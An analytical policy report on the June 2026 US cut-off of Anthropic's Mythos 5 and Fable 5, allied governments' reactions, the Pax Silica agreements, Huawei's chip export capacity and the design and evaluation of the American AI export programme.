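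On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the model returned worldwide the next day.

Foreign organisations that had used Mythos for cyber defence waited longer for access. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to a preview version, according to *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. On 30 June, when the first American organisations already had Mythos 5 back, Anthropic was still talking to the US government about its other partners, including the foreign ones.

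Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Foreign customers had no say in this change or in Anthropic's promise to give the US government earlier access to its most powerful new models for testing before release.

The practical damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and those that did could go back to an older model. Losing an established model would be much worse. A health ministry that screens 2,000 X-rays a day would have 36,000 waiting after 18 days if it had no other model ready and too few radiologists to read them. Keeping the images in the country or using a local data centre wouldn't have helped, because the order depended on who the users were, not where the computers were.

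In late June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This makes the episode harder to dismiss as a quarrel with Anthropic, which was on bad terms with the administration. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, Bove reported.

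The government had a legitimate concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. A French or Indian government might also withdraw a domestic model that it thought dangerous. June was different for foreign buyers because another country's government made the decision for them, overnight and without telling them why.

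### How other governments reacted

Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against accepting the cut-off. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, quote him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong so far, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", and as urging countries to "build out and diversify". Carney already wanted Canada to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, so the cut-off gave him another argument for diversifying.

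Macron was harsher. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, met in France that week, and Newsday (2026) reported that he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He was glad that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but he pleaded with Trump not to keep the technology at home and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

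He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's*, 2026). Some investors had a similar worry. Jim Reid, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, wrote that lasting restrictions would not be "great news for U.S. tech firms" (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026).

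"Nobody" was an exaggeration. In October the British tax authority chose Salesforce for an agreement of up to 15 years, four months after British users had lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Large organisations often have few good alternatives, and many use American software unrelated to the most advanced models. Macron's warning may apply better to the export programme's main targets, buyers who haven't yet committed to American systems.

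The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use the most advanced American models despite the restrictions. This would have made their access more predictable, but the United States would presumably still have decided who was approved, so partners would not have controlled their own access.

European Union officials differed in tone. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, told Al Jazeera that any solution should not be "discriminatory against partners". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who attended the same lunch as the AI executives, praised the United States for making companies act responsibly when introducing powerful models. She said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best ones.

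The Commission had already proposed laws that month to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries. On 25 June, with Fable 5 still unavailable, it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on technology supply chains. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The Commission was in effect trying to reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers while improving relations with them, which is a reasonable policy for a buyer that can't yet do without them.

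In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on users' nationality. Such checks might have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, but they would not have helped foreign customers such as a hospital in Nairobi.

The administration's public statements at the end of the episode were about American leadership. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said his office had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and strengthen that leadership. Neither statement included an assurance to foreign customers that the episode wouldn't be repeated. Four months before the order, Kratsios had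 answered fears of dependence by saying that buyers would own what they bought and keep control of their data, but that answer doesn't cover a model the buyer never owned.

The administration could offer buyers more assurance, without giving up its power to stop a dangerous model, by promising notice, a published reason and a period in which existing customers keep an older version. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) see the cut-off as part of a pattern in which American export controls swing between strict and lax. Buyers who sign a ten-year contract have to allow for several more swings.

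### What India signed

India joined Pax Silica on 20 February, the day Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. The United States had launched the initiative in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It covers minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

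The declaration commits India to little. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that adds no new policy on semiconductors. Its stated aims, which The Wire quotes from the initiative's website, include securing supply chains, exploring joint investment and reducing "coercive dependencies". The last phrase presumably refers to dependence on China, though Carney or Macron could have used it in June to describe dependence on the United States.

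India and the United States also signed a bilateral addendum, the AI Opportunity Partnership. They pledged to align their regulatory systems, strengthen supply chains for chips and energy, and encourage private companies to innovate, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. The pledge on regulation could matter most for sovereignty. If India regulates AI more like the United States, American companies will find it easier to sell there, and a future Indian government may find it awkward to adopt stricter rules. But the statement opens by acknowledging "a shared vision", diplomatic language that leaves India plenty of room to set its own rules.

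India had good reasons to sign. The Biden administration had put it in the middle group of the AI diffusion framework, which capped its access to chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a complete reversal of that approach because it aims to give trusted partners access to the full stack. It also describes Pax Silica as the front end of the American effort to promote that stack and contain Chinese technology. The agreements also helped repair relations. Raja Mohan (2026) writes in *India and the United States* that they renewed cooperation on technology after a turbulent 2025.

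Neither agreement protected India in June, when Indians lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, including people in Britain, Japan and the other countries that had founded Pax Silica. At the G7 summit, which Modi attended as a guest, he and Macron voiced concern that the United States could cut off access to its best models, according to *World leaders want American AI*, a report from the meeting.

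India stayed in Pax Silica but kept its options open. At a summit of the group later that month, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, said that countries should avoid relying too much on any one place or source for critical technology, South Asian Herald (2026) reported. He was speaking about supply chains in general, and most of those present probably thought of China first, but the advice applies equally to an Indian hospital network choosing an AI model.

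At the same summit, 35 countries signed a broader statement on AI opportunity, similar to the one India had signed in February. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories refer to "trusted collaboration" and fair competition, and "express [their] desire" for an approach that favours entrepreneurs.

In August, the State Department announced that it was seeking to commit up to $50 million to support Pax Silica with a system for verifying where AI-related goods come from, so that they move faster between member countries. The first trial is with Panama's ports and customs agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The system could help an Indian company get its chips on time, but it doesn't give the company any right to use an American model that runs on them.

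## Does the programme win business that China would otherwise take?

There is no evidence yet that the programme has taken business from China, because no company had announced a sale through it by early December 2026. China has few AI chips to spare for export and a tiny share of the AI cloud market abroad, but both were true before Commerce designated any packages. Its most successful AI exports are models that anyone can download for free, and the programme offers little to compete with them.

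### Why supporters think early sales matter

Supporters argue that a country's first large purchase of AI is hard to undo, so sales made now will bring revenue and influence for decades. Matthew Rose, an executive at the data company Snowflake, made this case in the May 2026 Washington Examiner article *America has a plan to win the AI export race*. Once a health ministry builds its hospitals' systems on one supplier's technology, its engineers learn the supplier's tools and its data follows the supplier's formats. Switching suppliers costs more every year, until the choice is, in Rose's words, "nearly impossible to reverse". Rose had an interest in the programme, because Snowflake went on to lead one of the designated packages.

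The America First Policy Institute adds that the popularity of Nvidia's chips reinforces itself, because developers write software for widely used chips and that software attracts more buyers. The institute expects exports to spread American technical standards, create jobs and weaken China's influence. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, argues that Chinese technology in other countries' systems would give Beijing new ways to spy on them and coerce them.

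Evidence supports some of this. According to the institute, American companies make about half of the world's chip sales, but the United States accounts for only a fifth of demand, so foreign customers clearly matter to them. Dependence on a supplier can also give the supplier's government power, as foreign users of Fable 5 learned in June.

An early choice of chips is probably hard to reverse. The research institute Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A Kenyan company would probably struggle to leave Nvidia too, although Huawei's weaker chips may explain as much of DeepSeek's difficulty as habit does. Models are much easier to replace. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium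 Group, points out that many companies already run several models side by side.

Supporters rely mainly on an analogy with telecoms to claim that the whole stack will lock buyers in. Winter-Levy and Tawil, who accept the programme's strategic logic but criticise its design, fear a repeat of the 5G rollout, when Chinese equipment became part of networks across the developing world. According to Goujon and colleagues, Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE have made about half of all 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018. Both companies had a protected home market and generous export finance from the state.

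The same history also undermines the claim that early choices of supplier last. Western suppliers had already built much of the world's mobile network when Chinese companies started from nothing in the 2000s, yet Huawei took customers from them. If AI chips need replacing every five years or so, buyers will have regular chances to change supplier, and an American lead in 2026 may be no safer than the one Western telecoms companies lost.

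The America First Policy Institute cites an older example, the contest between Europe's GSM and America's CDMA mobile-phone standards. The institute says CDMA was technically better, but GSM signed up more companies and had over 90 per cent of the market by 2014. This is good evidence that the better technology can lose, but weaker evidence that the loser gets shut out of the market. The third-generation networks that followed GSM used a form of CDMA, and the American company Qualcomm earned royalties on it.

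### What China offers

Huawei and Alibaba market "AI in a box", which CNAS describes as a bundle of Huawei chips, Alibaba cloud services and ready-trained models for customers with little technical experience. Kratsios chose the full-stack format with such offers in mind. According to IAPS, he explained that governments in poorer countries struggle to make sense of American companies' many products, while Chinese companies sell complete systems that are easy to understand.

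China also offers money and training. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* describes proposed cooperation centres with the African Union, South-East Asia and Latin America. The America First Policy Institute puts spending under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects, at more than $1 trillion between 2013 and 2023. That total includes ports and railways, so it is a poor guide to how much China lends for AI. The institute also cites a study in which the share of Chinese embassies' announcements that concerned AI cooperation rose from 2 per cent in 2022 to over 10 per cent in 2025. Announcements are easy to make, but the increase suggests that Chinese diplomats are doing the same job as the American officials who promote designated packages.

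Huawei has had trouble selling the chips themselves. In 2025 it offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia and closed no deals, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips*. That May a Malaysian official's office retracted her remarks about Huawei, and the company told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

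Huawei tried harder to win AI business overseas in 2026. In June, its cloud chief said it was considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). On 30 November, it began renting its newer Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers through its cloud service (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*). Renting suits a company with few chips because it can serve foreign customers without giving up the hardware.

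Malaysia's government could become the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, relayed a Bloomberg report that it was leaning towards Huawei for a national AI project worth about $494 million, though it had signed nothing by early September. The United States has warned that using the chip, the Ascend 910C, anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. BIS has since made American chips harder for Malaysian companies to buy by requiring a licence, which might add to Huawei's appeal.

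### How many chips can Huawei export?

There is no reliable figure for Huawei's exports, but its production sets a ceiling on them. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from the supply of memory, the scarcest component. It added up the memory that Chinese factories could make, the foreign memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled, and the memory that smugglers could bring in, then worked out how many chips Huawei could build with the total.

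| Huawei chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese for 240,000 chips, smuggled for 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | |

These 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate.

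Chinese customers want most of these chips. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at one data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 per cent and still can't meet demand. TrendForce relayed a report in late 2025 that Huawei had secured enough volume for exports, but that now looks optimistic.

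If, for illustration, Huawei exported 5 per cent of its output, the rest of the world would get 75,000 chips with the combined power of about 44,000 H100s. The abandoned diffusion framework would have let a single country in its middle group buy slightly more than that. Exports of 75,000 chips would be enough for Huawei to win a few prominent contracts, but not to equip a continent. At $20,000 a chip, Epoch AI's assumed price for the 950DT, Malaysia's $494 million would buy fewer than 25,000 even if the government spent all of it on chips. Ten projects of that size would take about a sixth of Huawei's total output.

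The Chinese government might think that worth the sacrifice. In July 2025 Trump administration officials feared that Huawei would lock in customers with small shipments and send larger ones later, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). But Malaysia would be taking a risk with the 910C, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory used to make it to run out in 2026.

Price could help Huawei once it has more chips. On Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 gives a buyer 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but the two offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed, which is how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory, often matters more for running a finished model, which is what most hospitals would do.

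So far, export controls have done more than export promotion to hold Huawei back, by restricting its access to foreign memory and to the machines that make advanced chips. Goujon and colleagues add that the United States has made some trade deals conditional on alignment with its export controls, and that Huawei's attempts to sell abroad "fizzled under the threat of US backlash".

CNAS considered strong controls essential to the programme's success. It warned that large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would make it easier for China to export its own chips. The administration now allows such sales case by case. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to one million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output. If Chinese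 companies bought that many, Huawei would have far more chips to spare for Malaysia or Egypt.

Goujon and colleagues find Chinese cloud providers "almost completely sidelined" outside China. They compared companies' spending on data centres, and in 2025 American companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones. This measures capacity and doesn't show which clouds customers in developing countries use.

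### Who uses Chinese models?

China does much better with models, although estimates of its share vary with what researchers count. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* measured visits to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese chat services in 135 countries, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). Goujon and colleagues counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, analysed 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share in individual countries, and Republic World (2026) reported the estimates for Africa.

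| Study | What it measured | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Visits to chat websites | 13 per cent at the peak in early 2025; about 7 per cent that August |
| Republic World, citing Microsoft | Use of DeepSeek in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger | 11 to 14 per cent in 2025 |
| ARY News, citing OpenRouter | Text processed through one service, Chinese open models only | 13 per cent on average in 2025; nearly 30 per cent at the peak |
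| Goujon and colleagues | Downloads of open-weight models in 2025 | 41 per cent, against 31 per cent for American models |

These figures are more consistent than they seem. Most people who chat with AI on a website use an American service, while developers who want a model to build on often choose a Chinese one. Website visits don't count the use of models that people run on their own computers, which is where Chinese developers are strongest. Downloads can overstate use, because one company can download a model many times and another can download it and never use it. They also don't show which country the users are in.

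The RAND figures also count against the theory that early choices last. The Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months, mostly because of DeepSeek, then fell by about half by August. A chat website is far easier to leave than a hospital system, but this is direct evidence about how people choose AI, and they changed their minds quickly.

Data on developing countries are poor. Microsoft wrote in *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) that DeepSeek's success reflects "growing Chinese momentum across Africa". Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, replied in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead there. But he thought cost pushed Africans towards open models, whether Chinese ones or Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's largest shares outside China include 56 per cent in Belarus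 and 49 per cent in Cuba, where promotion would not win over its users because American products are restricted or hard to get.

The America First Policy Institute makes the bolder claim that over 40 per cent of African smartphone users "default to using Chinese AI models", because the phone maker Transsion builds them into its phones. But many Africans own older phones, and people can ignore a built-in assistant. Microsoft's estimates for four African countries are much lower, although they cover only DeepSeek.

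Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 27.5 per cent in the Global North. Most working-age people in the Global South therefore haven't chosen a model yet, which supports the argument that the market is still open. The estimates are based on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, and don't separate American models from Chinese ones.

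### Do buyers want the whole bundle?

A buyer can combine parts of the American and Chinese stacks, because Chinese open-weight models run on American chips. Suppose a health ministry sends AI models 10 million simple requests a year, such as drafting appointment reminders, and 200,000 difficult ones, such as summarising a complicated case. This example uses invented prices of 10 cents a request for the best American model and 1 cent for a Chinese open-weight model on rented American chips.

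| | American model for everything | Chinese model for simple requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million simple requests | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| 200,000 difficult requests | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $1,020,000 | $120,000 |

The ministry saves 88 per cent by mixing models. Goujon and colleagues report savings of up to 90 per cent for companies that divide their work this way. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, nearly halved its AI spending while using more AI, partly by sending its engineers' requests to Chinese models by default.

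A designated consortium can't offer this mixture, because Commerce keeps Chinese models out of the packages. It could offer American open-weight models, but they are weaker. In a ranking that Goujon and colleagues published in August, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored higher than the open models from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends more support for open models in the United States. Such support might do more to win over a cost-conscious ministry than adding another American company to a package.

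Bundles do suit some buyers. Rose describes a hospital that gets nothing from a diagnostic model because it has no one to prepare the data, train the doctors or connect the model to patient records. A ministry with few specialists may gladly pay one supplier to take responsibility for the whole service, but it has no obvious reason to care whether every part is American. IAPS also notes that companies rarely build data centres for a fixed list of applications, and that a package covering everything leaves a country's own developers little to build on.

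For the United States, the main advantage of a bundle is that a customer for American chips may also commit to American models. Commerce's rules don't require that commitment, so a customer could buy only the chips and run a free Chinese model on them. American companies would still do well from that sale because hardware is expensive, and China would earn little at first. Policy Circle expects Chinese companies to sell cloud capacity, security tools and training later to governments that have downloaded a model.

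The supply of free Chinese models may also shrink. The Wire China reports that Alibaba's latest Qwen models are closed and available only by subscription, and that another developer, MiniMax, now wants a share of the income from particularly profitable uses. A ministry that had planned on free updates might then reconsider American models.

### Deals that would have happened anyway

Even a package that sells well might achieve little. Winter-Levy and Tawil fear that the programme will mainly take credit for sales that American companies would have made without it, and win over few of the governments it was designed for. Their test is additionality, the share of supported business that would not have happened without the support. Taking business from China is a narrower goal, as the possible outcomes show:

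| Without federal help, the buyer would have chosen | Extra American exports? | Business taken from China? |
|---|---|---|
| The same American company, or another one | No | No |
| A French, Korean or local company | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing, for lack of money or a suitable offer | Yes | Only if a Chinese company would have made the sale later |

The first project marketed as part of the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already had customers. Winter-Levy and Tawil treat the project as a warning sign. One project doesn't establish a pattern, but the programme's design favours such deals because companies choose the countries and can make the most convincing case for places where they already sell.

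Winter-Levy and Tawil's second complaint is that a federal label makes the package an easy target for opponents in countries that worry about depending on the United States. They cite France, which put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, argued for years about whether the US government could get at the data, and finally moved to a French supplier. Microsoft had no federal label there. A health ministry elsewhere might well prefer to buy from Microsoft without the US government's involvement.

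The best evidence on the other side is research, cited by the America First Policy Institute, which found that each dollar of EXIM financing led to $4.50 of additional American exports. But that result covers exports of all kinds, and a large technology company selling to a rich ally probably needs the help less than a typical EXIM client. The research also doesn't cover diplomatic support or faster licensing, the benefits most designated companies are likely to use.

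### What critics and supporters would change

Winter-Levy and Tawil want the Commerce Department to publish a list of priority markets: large, strategically important countries that might otherwise become locked into Chinese technology. They would require a company to name the obstacle to each deal and explain how federal help would remove it. In rare cases, they want officials to start the process by writing down what a foreign government needs, inviting American companies to respond and letting that government choose.

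CNAS had made similar recommendations before Commerce wrote its rules. It wanted the programme to concentrate on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American strategy requires, and to spend public money only on exports that wouldn't happen without it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *American AI Exports Program* (2025) instead asked Commerce to put close allies first, including Israel, Japan and South Korea, partly because their companies could help the American military.

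The Korean data centre would satisfy FDD but fail Winter-Levy and Tawil's test. Both positions make sense because FDD mainly wants stronger alliances and secure technology, while Winter-Levy and Tawil want to sway undecided governments. But if the aim is to take business from China, the programme should not spend its limited staff and money on an ally that would have bought American anyway.

| Proposal | Made by | What Commerce has done |
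|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on contested markets | Winter-Levy and Tawil; CNAS | Published no list; consortia may choose any foreign market |
| Put close allies first | FDD | Set no such preference |
| Make companies name the obstacle to a deal | Winter-Levy and Tawil | Asks pre-set consortia what help they want and who their competitors are |
| Let companies offer only some layers | CNAS | Allowed for on-demand deals; pre-set consortia must offer all five |
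| Have officials start some deals | Winter-Levy and Tawil | Suggested this in March; the November reports describe companies applying |
| Check owners from adversary countries with stakes of 10 per cent, or 5 per cent in sensitive sectors | FDD | Bars majority ownership, with a stricter rule for models |
| Reserve about $75 billion of EXIM and DFC capacity for AI | America First Policy Institute | No reserved amount announced |

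Commerce has adopted the most practical of these ideas, support for individual deals, and largely left the strategic choices to companies. It prefers cases where American involvement could sway the buyer, which is close to testing whether the support would change the outcome. But an applicant for a pre-set package can argue that it meets this preference without naming a buyer.

More money would not solve this problem. If Commerce can't tell which deals need help, reserving $75 billion would let it support more deals that don't need help as well as more that do. Publishing a list of countries also has drawbacks. A government might resent being described as a prize, and could use its place on the list to bargain for better terms. Commerce could give companies the list privately, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge the results.

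CNAS wants buyers to be able to switch suppliers easily, but it also hopes that the programme will "lock in an enduring advantage" for American and allied exporters. These aims are in tension, because a ministry that can replace one American model with another in a week can usually replace it with a Chinese one just as quickly. American companies would have to keep such a customer by offering a better or cheaper product.

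Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that the deals that pass their test, those that would not happen without government support, are also the most likely to be bad ones, such as a data centre with too few customers to pay for itself. Commerce would have to find projects that make business sense but face an obstacle that officials can remove, perhaps a dispute over where patient data may be stored.

### How to measure the programme's effect

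The simplest approach would be to compare similar bids with and without designation. In an invented example, designated consortia make 40 bids abroad and win 20, while comparable American companies without designation make 40 and win 16. At the second group's success rate, the designated consortia would have won 16 contracts anyway, so the programme added only four. If Chinese companies were the likely winners of one of those four, the programme took one contract from China.

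Even this result could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need nearly 400 bids in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 40 and 50 per cent, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The programme has 33 packages and may take years to produce that many bids. Researchers could detect a much larger effect sooner.

The groups also have to be comparable. Commerce chose 33 packages from 78 applications, presumably preferring the stronger ones, so designated companies would probably win more contracts even if designation did nothing. Because Commerce doesn't score proposals, researchers can't compare those that just passed with those that just failed. They could instead compare one company's bids before and after designation, or its bids in countries with and without an American trade officer.

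A random test would be more convincing. When Commerce has more requests for help than its officers can handle, it could draw lots among equally deserving deals and compare those that got help with those that didn't. Companies would dislike this, and officials would not want to leave an important contract to chance, but Commerce could exempt the few deals that matter most.

Before deciding whether to help with any deal, Commerce could at least record which companies are bidding, where they come from, how far the talks have gone, and what is holding them up. It should keep the same record for deals it turns down, and find out a year later who won. It should give little weight to a Chinese bid if the only evidence for it is the applicant's paperwork. Commerce started taking on-demand applications on 30 November, so it could still collect this information from nearly the first deal.
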